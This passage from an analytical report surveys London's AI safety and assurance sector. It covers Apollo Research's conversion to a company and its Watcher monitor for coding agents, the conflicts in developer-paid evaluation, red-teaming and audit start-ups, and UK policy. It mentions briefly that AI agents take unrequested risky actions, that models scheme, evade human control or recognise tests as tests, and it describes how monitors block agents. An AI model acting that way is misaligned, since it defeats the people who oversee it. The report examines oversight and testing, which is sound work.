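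The company then sold shares in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial fundraising from investors. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, joined by investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise, but Apollo did not disclose the total. The money is for developing products. Donors still fund part of the governance work and some research, so they now need to make sure that their grants don't mainly improve a product that investors own.

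Apollo had not settled the nonprofit's future when it announced the conversion. It said the nonprofit would spend its remaining funds on its mission, for example on the science of scheming or building the field of evaluations. The new company does both, which makes it an obvious candidate for the nonprofit's grants. If it received them, it would get back some of the money it had paid for the intellectual property. The nonprofit would need directors with no stake in the company to decide whether such a grant was justified.

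### What the mission directors can block

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had only three seats in January 2026, so there was one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo. He left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

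His character may be a better safeguard than his vote. The table assumes that each director has one vote and that a proposal needs a majority of the whole board:

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Other directors they need to block a proposal | Other directors they need to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Kokotajlo can't block a decision alone. The other two directors could outvote him to accept a contract that he thought would compromise Apollo's work. His position would be weaker on a board of five, and Apollo hasn't announced any obligation to add the sixth seat. Even with six seats, the four other directors could overrule both mission directors if they all agreed. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, requires every director's consent when a board acts in writing without a meeting, but the majority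 could avoid this requirement by holding a meeting.

Even without a veto, Kokotajlo can normally use his position as a director to inspect the company's records, question its executives and put his objections in the minutes. He could also resign publicly, which would hurt a company that depends on its reputation for honesty, though his duty of confidentiality might stop him from giving his reasons. His special mandate should make it harder for shareholders to complain that he had neglected their returns.

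In January, Apollo did not explain who can appoint and remove mission directors. Shareholders usually have that power, and if they do at Apollo, they could replace a troublesome mission director with a more agreeable one. Apollo wrote that it was still working on further safeguards. One useful safeguard would be to require a mission director's consent before the company withheld an evaluation result or weakened its conflict-of-interest policy.

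### Selling software that watches coding agents

Apollo's product, Watcher, supervises coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a programmer. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced it in February with Tailscale, which makes private networking software. The two sides of Apollo's monitoring team are meant to help each other, with researchers designing better monitors and customers' use showing where those monitors fail.

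Apollo Research's monitoring system, Watcher, compares what an AI agent is about to do with what the person asked for, according to the company's *AI Agent Monitoring*. It lets routine steps through and blocks risky ones, such as an unrequested change to a live system, and explains why. It also reviews past sessions and keeps a record for the customer's security team. Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes the system as based on tens of thousands of real sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure.

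The customers are companies whose programmers use such agents. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* puts Watcher's use at trillions of tokens a month, across multinationals and younger companies that build agents. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. If one engineer's agents process a billion tokens a month, just 2,000 engineers could account for two trillion. Apollo does not give its revenue, and token use is a poor guide to it because anyone can now use a version of Watcher for free. Apollo asks teams that want to run it on their own servers to get in touch, and presumably charges at least some of them.

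Watcher could also be valuable for research because, unlike CLTR's collection of incidents, it covers uneventful sessions too. Apollo could therefore estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, and it plans to publish risk reports based on large-scale use. Companies that install a monitor may be more careful than most, but their rate of agent misbehavior would still be more informative than a count of incidents from screenshots.

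### San Francisco and Washington

Apollo Research started with eight people, and its team page listed about 37 in July 2026. Three people worked in its new San Francisco office in May, and it wanted more than ten there by the end of the year, which would be about a quarter of its staff if it didn't grow much elsewhere. It was still hiring researchers in London for its scheming and monitoring teams.

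Apollo also planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, because the American government had become much more interested in its work. The office would focus on what scheming and loss of control mean for national security and government purchases of AI. On 30 September Hobbhahn testified before a Senate homeland security subcommittee. The May headcount for San Francisco appears to be the latest Apollo has published, and it has given none for Washington.

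### Paid by the companies it tests

Developers pay for at least some of Apollo's evaluations. Under a policy published in November 2025, Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both, and some decline. Neither company gave amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo depends on OpenAI.

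Apollo won't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without that rule, a developer could reward a favourable report with a donation. A developer could still offer another contract, and an evaluator could earn it without lying, by choosing an easier test or describing a worrying result more gently. Jobs are another possible reward, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the rules for its assessors.

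OpenAI has also required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research based on their work for it, according to contract excerpts it released in 2025. OpenAI said it used these reviews to protect confidential information and check facts, but an evaluator that needs a client's approval has a reason to choose its words carefully. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, which is odd for a company that is supposed to judge OpenAI's models impartially.

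Apollo's Watcher works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so Apollo has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with both companies. But Apollo has also tested Anthropic's own monitor for Claude Code, which decides whether to allow an agent's next action, and later a review system for Codex. Both do some of what Watcher does, so Apollo could also gain from judging them too harshly, since weaknesses in a built-in monitor give customers a reason to install another one.

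The main argument for charging developers is that grants can't pay for enough testing. The two Open Philanthropy grants totalled about $3.7 million. That would pay about 14 researchers for a year at the top of Apollo's 2025 salary range of £100,000 to £200,000, with nothing left for rent or computing. Developers release new models much faster than a small group can examine them thoroughly. Free testing also means charities subsidise some of the world's richest start-ups.

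This is a good reason to make developers pay, but it doesn't follow that each should choose its own evaluator and negotiate the fee. An independent body could collect money from all of them and assign the work. Apollo's policy allows for this, because it describes direct payment as the arrangement to use until the field is developed enough for other methods.

Apollo's conduct so far gives some reassurance. As a nonprofit, it advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. As a company, it publicly criticised OpenAI in December 2026, less than three weeks after announcing its pilot there. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access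 OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two companies were still talking.

Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It judged that OpenAI had given Apollo less access than announced, and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to investigate. Apollo had earlier acknowledged that even the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

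Apollo's complaint about the access OpenAI gave it suggests that it cares about more than its next contract. But publishing a damaging conclusion about a client's model is harder than complaining about access, and Apollo has yet to publish either of its two planned reports. The pilot occupies six people, about one in six of the staff Apollo listed in July. If OpenAI doesn't widen the access, Apollo will have to either finish an assessment that may be too narrow to support any conclusion or give up its place inside the company.

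## Start-ups that test, audit and explain AI systems

Apollo tests models for the few companies that build the most powerful ones. A group of smaller firms sells mainly to the many organisations that use AI, such as banks, recruiters and the armed forces. These customers usually get their AI from someone else, and want to know whether using it will break a law, embarrass them or expose them to attackers.

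### What the customer pays for

An employer that wants software to rank job applications could buy three different services.

An assurance firm would read the developer's records, run the software on past job applications and report whether it complies with discrimination law and the employer's policies. A red team might find that an applicant can make the software reveal other people's applications. The team would report such weaknesses in order of seriousness and suggest fixes. An interpretability firm might discover that the ranking depends heavily on postcodes, which the developer never intended.

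Fear of an incident seems to be the main reason customers buy security tests. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security and 200 that sell software security. Most sellers with very interested clients attributed that interest to fear of data breaches, disruption or attacks through a supplier. Over half mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contracts, which can oblige a company to prove to its own clients that its systems are secure. These are sellers' impressions of their customers, and few AI firms answered each question. Insurers seem to matter little so far, though some sellers suggested that demand would grow if cyber insurers started to require certain protections.

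Britain has no general law requiring audits of AI, but companies have legal reasons to buy them. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, has pointed out that its members can already hold firms accountable for how their AI systems operate. Some British customers also consider foreign laws, notably the European Union's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). But most buyers of assurance at that time mainly wanted to protect their reputations.

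### Holistic AI's audits

Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim started Holistic AI at University College London, according to the company's *Our Foundation*. The company dates from 2020. In December 2024 it had an office in Soho and between 11 and 50 staff, and its entry in Speeda Edge's company database, *Holistic AI*, listed no outside funding. It has since shifted towards the United States, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists its headquarters as California and the two founders as joint chief executives. The company names Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as customers.

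Its software includes more than 35 measures of bias and 30 methods for reducing it. Customers use the platform to map the risks of their AI systems, and get a report with recommended safeguards.

One common measure of bias is the impact ratio. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the software shortlists 200 men and 150 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City makes employers that use such software get an independent audit of these ratios every year and publish a summary, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can therefore meet the audit requirement with a low ratio, though it may still face a discrimination claim.

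Having 35 measures is useful, but they can conflict. Suppose a job requires a licence that 50% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants hold. Software that makes no mistakes will select people at those rates, giving an impact ratio of 0.8. To raise the ratio to 1, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. Somebody has to decide which measure matters most for the job, and a customer that wants a good report has a reason to favour the one that makes its software look best. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, found that about 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm.

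Holistic AI has added other services to its audits, including red-teaming and a search for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's knowledge. Offering the search makes commercial sense, because a large company has to find these tools before it can audit them.

### Advai's tests for the armed forces

Advai was also founded in 2020. Its London origin is less clearly documented than Holistic AI's, but it was issuing statements from London by October 2023, when it announced that it was working with the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. Carruthers (2023), in *DSIT (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) and the Frontier AI Taskforce*, wrote that the company grew out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Its chief executive is co-founder David Sully, according to EPCC, the University of Edinburgh supercomputing centre that supplies Advai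 with computing power.

Advai measures the performance, security, bias and robustness of AI systems (robustness is how well a system copes with conditions that differ from its training). It sells to banks, insurers, public bodies and the armed forces. The company claims in its FinTech Connect exhibitor profile, *Advai*, that it cuts the time needed to choose an AI model from months to weeks.

Advai's most prominent product is the AI Model Arena, which it developed with the Ministry of Defence's AI centre and a national security investment fund. Advai (2025) argued that officials had to choose between suppliers based on slick demonstrations, and that the pilot projects meant to help them choose were slow and expensive. The Arena puts suppliers' models through the same tests, based on military uses, so that officials can compare the results. DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to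 support suppliers* (2025) reported that the platform was due by mid-March 2026 and that Advai had already tested models side by side for the Royal Navy.

An invented example shows why the choice of tests matters. Model A identifies ships correctly in 95% of clear images but only 60% of foggy ones. For Model B, the figures are 90% and 85%. Model A would win the contract if its supplier demonstrated it on a sunny day, but Model B makes fewer mistakes overall if more than one image in six is foggy. A navy that knows how often it will encounter fog can work this out from the test report, as long as the tests included foggy images.

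### Mindgard's search for weaknesses

Mindgard, the best-funded specialist in red-teaming, now works from London but was not founded there. Peter Garraghan and Neeraj Suri, who studied computer security at Lancaster University, co-founded it as a spin-out from the university in 2022. London's own start-ups have to compete with it for customers and staff.

Mindgard has raised about $42 million in three rounds. It raised £3 million in 2023 from the venture capital firms IQ Capital and Lakestar. In late 2024 it raised $8 million, when it had a team of 15 and planned to keep its research and engineering in London, according to Digital Watch's *Mindgard secures funding to tackle AI vulnerabilities*. In August 2026 it raised another $30 million, or £22.2 million according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle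 security for AI models and applications* (2026) attributed this round to strong demand as companies found more serious vulnerabilities in their AI systems. By comparison, Britain's dedicated cyber security firms raised £184 million in 47 deals in 2025, or about £3.9 million per deal, according to *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026).

Customers connect a working AI system to Mindgard's software, which automatically tests it against a library of known threats. The software looks for weaknesses that appear only when the system is running, such as an image classifier being fooled by small changes to a picture. The tests run continuously because a new model or changed instruction can bring back a weakness the customer had already fixed.

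The library also needs constant updates. Garraghan told TechCrunch (2024) that the company's ties to Lancaster would help it keep up, and Mindgard was due to own the intellectual property from the work of 18 more doctoral researchers. The arrangement gives Mindgard a supply of new research that most start-ups could not afford to fund, though the university gives up rights it might have licensed more widely.

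An automated red team may find no successful attacks on a system that is still vulnerable. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, there is 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot that receives 100,000 similar attempts a month could still let about 100 succeed. The estimate covers only the kinds of attack in the red team's library.

### Leap Laboratories changes its product

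Leap Laboratories, or Leap Labs, set out in 2023 to explain AI models and now sells a system for finding patterns in scientific data. Jessica Rumbelow, who has a doctorate in machine learning, founded it with Jugal Patel, who had worked in finance and operations. The company has an office in London.

The idea goes back to 2019, when Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology and wondered what they had learned. According to Leap Labs, she found that her models had sometimes learned things she did not know. She later became known for her work on glitch tokens, odd strings of text that are in a language model's vocabulary but rarely appear in its training data. When researchers asked a model to repeat one, it might produce an unrelated word or refuse. The finding showed that a model could fail at a task a child could do, for reasons that ordinary testing would probably never uncover.

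*Jessica Rumbelow*, a grant page from the AI risk fund ARM Fund, describes a plan to automate interpretability for many kinds of model and fund long-term research through commercial applications. At its launch, Leap Labs was building a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would supply a model, ideally with its training data, and receive readable explanations of what the model had learned. The company expected to charge for access and perhaps offer it free or cheaply to some researchers. It was also considering becoming a public benefit corporation.

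Leap Labs' founders expected governments to start regulating and auditing powerful models, and wanted those audits to be based on good interpretability research. They aimed to get every leading AI developer to adopt a safety-focused system. The company called using interpretability for science "an important side quest".

The side quest has since become the product. Leap's Discovery Engine starts with a table of data rather than a model. For a plant breeder, it might work like this:

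1. The breeder supplies records of soil, rainfall, fertiliser and yield from several hundred fields.
2. The engine trains a neural network to predict yield from the other columns.
3. Interpretability methods identify the combinations of conditions that the network relies on.
4. The breeder gets a report of the patterns, for example that a fertiliser helps only in acidic soil.

*The Discovery Engine*, the company's paper on the system, reports that the system is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needs only hundreds of samples. It also describes the system's search as "free of bias and assumptions", but that is too strong, because somebody chose which fields to measure and what to record. Searching a small table also risks finding false patterns. Twenty columns contain 190 possible pairs, and if one unrelated pair in 20 looks connected by chance, a search will turn up nine or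 ten false patterns. Any system of this kind has to check its findings on fresh data, and the breeder still needs an experiment to show that the fertiliser causes the higher yield.

According to The AI Conference, an industry event, Leap Labs chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets, partly because crop data resembles pharmaceutical data and some large companies work in both fields. The company is venture-funded and has a team of eight, according to its job notice *Senior ML Researcher*.

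Leap doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly, but the commercial reasons are fairly clear. The leading AI developers it hoped to supply can hire their own interpretability researchers, and no regulator has made them buy explanations from outside. A company that sells seeds can make money from a discovery about crops. Leap's research still advances methods for interpreting neural networks, so some of it may help safety. But its customers want to learn about their crops and materials, and have little reason to pay Leap to test chatbots for deception.

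### Newcomers that watch AI agents

The firms attracting attention in 2026 have moved from chatbots to agents, following their customers. Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M* (2026) describes a platform for managing the AI agents a company uses across its business, a market close to that of Apollo's monitoring software. In December, Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) reported that Conscium would place agents among simulated colleagues and adversaries before anyone gave them real work. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when a colleague pushes it to hurry or an outsider tries to mislead it, so this pilot addresses safety researchers' concerns more closely than most commercial tests do.

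### How big the market is

The government's main estimate counts 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024. Together they added £1.01 billion to the economy and employed 12,572 people. Most were not specialists:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Firms with a wider range of services | 182 |
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and have in-house assurance | 33 |

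The 84 specialists contributed about £360 million. Between 47% and 69% of all the suppliers were in London, a wide range mainly because they are hard to locate. A government study a year earlier had found 17 specialists, but some of the apparent increase is probably due to researchers looking specifically for assurance firms, whereas the earlier study covered the entire AI industry.

Besides testing, DSIT also included advice, training and help with procedures in the £1.01 billion. That total is about 9% of the £11.8 billion that *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* gives for the whole British AI sector. The two studies used different methods, but such a high share suggests that DSIT defined assurance broadly.

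Forecasts vary even more. In 2024 DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate of about 18% a year. Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible total to £18.8 billion, assuming that the barriers to wider use of AI would fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

The newest count found 111 providers of AI security in Britain, up from 66 a year earlier. It can't be compared with the 524 because it leaves out firms that check only for things like bias or legal compliance. Of the 50 providers that answered the survey, 19 were in London and 15 had at least 250 employees, so AI security is probably a sideline for many of them. Sellers reported that 35% of their AI security services were free and 37% cost at least £50,000 a year. Some of the free services may be trials, since several firms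 were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Frontier work is probably a small part of the total, although none of these figures separates frontier models from ordinary software. The specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for the 2024 study, 94% knew of compliance audits and only 35% had heard of red-teaming. Faculty's three contracts with AISI, among the largest known British purchases of outside work on frontier risks at the time, came to less than 0.2% of £1.01 billion. A precise estimate is impossible because the study's 225 AI developers include both small companies checking their own chatbots and large laboratories testing frontier models, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

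Customers also have little way of knowing how good an audit is. In 2024 Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. In June 2026 techUK, the technology industry's trade body, still complained in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that the field lacked an agreed set of skills or a professional body to uphold standards.

### Will customers pay for safety?

The hopeful argument is that companies can't rely on AI they don't trust, so as they use more of it, they will pay more people to test it. Engineers who learn to find weaknesses in a bank's chatbot could later examine more dangerous systems, using tools the bank helped to fund. Sales also free an organisation from depending on a few donors. Mindgard's latest funding round was nearly as large as all the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, across all its causes.

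Red-teaming supports this argument best, because companies that want to protect their data and researchers who worry about misuse both want systems that resist manipulation. The argument is weaker for interpretability, as Leap's change of product suggests, and for scheming, which few buyers of office software have reason to ask about.

The objection is that customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, while the gravest risks fall on everyone else. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind the 2024 estimate, lists "positive externalities", or benefits to people other than the buyer, among the barriers to growth. Suppose a £100,000 test would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the disaster would cost the company £5 million and the public £500 million. The test is worth £50,000 a year to the company and £5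 million to the public, so a company that considers only its own interests won't buy it. Making the company pay for the public's losses would help, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Frontier Economics also lists information asymmetries, where one side of a sale knows more than the other. Customers that can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one will often choose the cheaper test, so careful testers may have to cut corners to compete.

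A company that rents a model can let Mindgard attack its chatbot, but it can't show anyone how the developer trained the model. DSIT found that outside firms need access to a model's development to build good assurance tools, and that the companies being audited may refuse access to protect confidential information. A customer can therefore fix its own product while the tendencies Apollo looks for remain in the underlying model.

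The market for AI assurance in defence isn't flourishing either, even though externalities should be less of a problem there, because a government bears much of the harm to its country if its military AI fails. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), which summarises a study by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Imperial College London, reports barriers to both supply and demand.

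Some companies will still pay to have the most serious risks examined. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into embedded evaluation, more than 20 times what Mindgard has raised. But only a handful of developers are paying for this work. They choose their own evaluators and could stop paying, and so far they have given most of the work to organisations they already know.

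A law could create steadier demand. About half of the AI security firms in the 2026 survey said that legislation would encourage them to offer more, though 71% said that client demand would. Researchers writing for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, want the government to plan for mandatory assurance standards within three years and to fund new tools.

Customers' purchases would then depend on what the law required. New York employers buy bias audits because the city requires them, and an auditor can calculate the required impact ratio in an afternoon. A law requiring evidence that a model does not scheme would need a test that experts trusted, but frontier models already identify many of Apollo's tests as tests.

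## The British government as client and partner

The British government already pays for some testing that private customers have little reason to buy. It signs contracts with London's independent organisations, gives research grants, and exchanges staff with the wider field. The known payments to London groups are small compared with AISI's own budget, and these groups compete with universities and American organisations for the government's attention.

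### The partners of 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, needed people who understood frontier models quickly. In its first 11 weeks it recruited an advisory board and professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and announced four research partnerships, according to AISI's *First Progress Report*. A longer list in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* has nine partners:

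| Partner | Country | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| Advai | Britain (London) | Testing AI systems |
| Faculty | Britain (London) | AI consulting |
| ARC Evals, now METR | United States | Testing frontier models |
| Center for AI Safety | United States | Safety research |
| Collective Intelligence Project | United States | New ways of governing technology |
| Gryphon Scientific | United States | Biosecurity |
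| RAND | United States | Policy research |
| Redwood Research | United States | Safety research |
| Trail of Bits | United States | Cyber security |

Two of the nine organisations were from London and the other seven were American. None was a university, though the Taskforce itself included professors from Oxford and Cambridge.

The word "partner" covered quite different arrangements. Faculty had a contract worth £487,325. Before the November summit, ARC Evals was to help assess risks from models slightly beyond the current frontier, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. Trail of Bits began collaborating on cyber security under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The Taskforce promised only to engage with Redwood and RAND. Being listed as a partner therefore doesn't show that an organisation received money or did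 much work.

Apollo Research is not among the nine, but it built its share-trading demonstration for the summit, held when the group was five months old. It later presented the accompanying paper at an academic workshop on AI agents. For a new group with a funding gap, an invitation to show its work to governments was probably worth more than a small contract.

### Contracts and grants

Faculty's three contracts are the clearest record of AISI paying one of these organisations. Together they were worth about £1.84 million, less than 3% of AISI's current annual budget of £66 million. Under a contract, officials choose the question and the supplier often does the work in confidence, whereas researchers funded by a grant usually propose the question themselves and publish the answer.

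AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s observatory of AI incidents. The grant also gave CLTR some of the government's credibility. When the law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote about the resulting study, it presented the findings as coming from both CLTR and AISI. The association with government helps a small think tank get attention, but readers may mistake its count of posts on X for an official estimate.

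The Alignment Project, which is much larger, funds alignment research, including work on systems that become capable of evading human control. In a written answer in December 2025, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan said that AISI's job was to build evidence on such risks so that the government could understand them.

AISI first announced more than £15 million for the project, together with other governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, later reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries. He and his colleagues thought about 100 were very promising, but he wrote that they were £13–17 million short of the money to fund them. The project eventually reached £30 million, according to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and other AISI researchers went on to found. The original sum and the shortfall add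 up to £28–32 million, so AISI seems to have closed most or all of the gap.

If about 100 projects shared the £30 million, each would get £300,000 on average, enough to employ two researchers for a year at the middle of Apollo's 2025 pay range. Some of the money is not British public money. Like Longview, AISI has specialists who choose projects that other people help to pay for.

It is unclear how much of the £30 million reached London's independent organisations, or how it was divided between universities and American groups. The team that ran the project was especially interested in theory. One of its aims is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if developers give it enough time and data. No such proof exists for neural networks as powerful as today's, so researchers must start with simplified cases. This work probably suits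 university mathematicians and computer scientists better than Advai or Holistic AI, whose customers want finished products tested. Among the London groups, Apollo's recent work on the theory of training is the closest match.

### The plan for an assurance industry

The government has a separate plan for commercial testers. In DSIT's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the government committed to bringing together a consortium to work towards an assurance profession, writing a framework of the skills assessors need, and setting up an innovation fund.

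The consortium is meant to help customers tell a careful audit from a superficial one. It plans to develop a code of ethics and, eventually, a certification scheme for people who check AI systems, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. It will also specify what access to models and systems assessors need. This could help a small firm negotiate with a reluctant developer, since the firm could point to an agreed standard instead of its own preferences, but the consortium can't make the developer grant that access.

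By June 2026, BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading on qualifications, and the National Physical Laboratory and AISI were leading on innovation and measurement. techUK, a trade body, was running the industry advisory group. It represents both companies that would be audited and companies that do the auditing, and the two may want very different things from a standard on access.

techUK was also more optimistic about demand than the government's survey of security firms. It wrote that investors were asking for evidence of assurance before putting money into companies, and that insurers were taking it into account. It considered procurement especially important because most organisations buy their AI rather than build it. The state could use this itself. If every department required an independent test before buying an AI system, as the Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena allows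 it to do, assurance firms would gain a large customer without any new law.

The innovation fund is worth £11 million, and the government expected to open applications in spring 2026. It focuses on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, which include defence, financial services and life sciences. According to the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund supports new assurance methods because more transformative AI will bring new difficulties. A reliable way to test agents might therefore qualify, while existing methods such as bias audits would be a poor fit.

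The fund would provide about £21,000 per firm if it were divided equally among the 524 firms that the government counted in 2024, or about £131,000 each if only the 84 specialists shared it. In August 2026, Mindgard alone raised twice the fund's total value. The fund could pay for a few useful prototypes, but the firms that build them would still have to find customers.

### A minister promises standards

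On 12 October 2026 Narayan, by then the minister for AI with a seat at the Cabinet table, gave a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectorate. Earlier laws had done little for children in the mills because the state couldn't enforce them. The inspectorate began with four people, but Narayan credited it with establishing that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

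For outside testers, the most relevant announcement was that AISI would take a significant role in shaping technical standards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that AISI published technical guidance the same afternoon on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. If AISI supplied agreed criteria for a safe result, a firm such as Apollo or Faculty could check a model against them, and its client would find it harder to dismiss the result as one group's opinion.

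Standards could also be awkward for AISI, since it tests the same models. If AISI rejected a tester's method, the tester might reasonably wonder whether the method was bad or just different from AISI's own.

Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). AISI has no right to see a model, unlike the factory inspectors of 1833, who had a legal right to enter a mill.

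### What the Commons committee found missing

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began questioning developers and officials about that arrangement the next day. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, two of which matter most to London's testers.

AISI has no legal power to get access to models, so it depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also doesn't guarantee that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. An independent tester has the same problem, with the added difficulty that it may be paid by the company whose model it is testing.

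The other gap is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. A developer can announce that its model passed the company's own tests, and nobody outside the company has to confirm it. Filling this gap could do more for London's organisations than filling the first, because a duty to have claims verified would make developers find a verifier, whereas a power of access might only let AISI do more testing itself. Parliament would still have to decide whether developers could choose their own verifier, as most do now.

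Either law would have limited reach. The committee noted that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then delay or skip its British release. Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A London firm can test those without permission, but once a dangerous model has been published, it is too late to keep it from spreading.

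The committee also thought that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which would bring growth and influence over how AI develops. It had heard evidence on this in April 2026, in a session about AI and the workforce. The idea is plausible, since Apollo already tests models for American developers, and ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, which may need outside help as AISI did in 2023. But the exporters tend to move closer to their customers or change owners. Holistic AI now has its headquarters in California, Accenture owns Faculty, and Apollo has become an American type of company with a growing office in San Francisco. Britain would still gain jobs from the work done in London, but much of the profit might go abroad.

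### Who gave evidence

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses for the inquiry's opening session on 13 October: four individual experts, four representatives of AI developers, and three officials, including Henry de Zoete, AISI's director. None of the witnesses represented an independent London organisation, and Google DeepMind was the only developer with roots in London.

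The session was designed to set critics against companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left, and how MPs then put their evidence to the companies. People with inside knowledge were a sensible choice for this, but Apollo and Faculty could have told MPs what an outside tester is and isn't allowed to see.

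Apollo did have an indirect connection to the first panel. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director, was a member, though the committee listed him only as head of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, raised independent checking again when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee of MPs on 30 November. Byrne (2026) recorded in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham suggested the independent experts in his proposed guardrails could work inside the companies. Apollo Research had asked for much the same thing two months earlier.

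Byrne asked how this would work when Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some were worried enough to want intervention. He presented the guardrails as the start of a conversation about international rules. He left open whether an evaluator could publish something the developer wanted to keep private. Apollo's and METR's independence may depend most on that question.

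### People who move between them

Staff carry knowledge between the government and outside organisations in ways that contracts don't record, for example through CLTR's secondments. Ian Hogarth moved from venture capital to chairing the Taskforce, and Jade Leung, who had worked on CLTR's *Future Proof* report, became AISI's chief technology officer.

Irving agreed to leave DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started the following April. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favourite job so far and credited AISI with greatly improving how the British government discussed AI risks. He left to return to the Bay Area for family reasons and became chief scientist of Resolution. In that role he gave evidence to the Commons committee alongside Kokotajlo.

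Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from AISI's alignment team, also left to co-found Resolution, and more AISI researchers were due to follow. Resolution wants to raise an initial $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It will be based mainly in Berkeley, with some people working remotely from London. If it had chosen London as its base, it could soon have been the city's largest independent safety research group.

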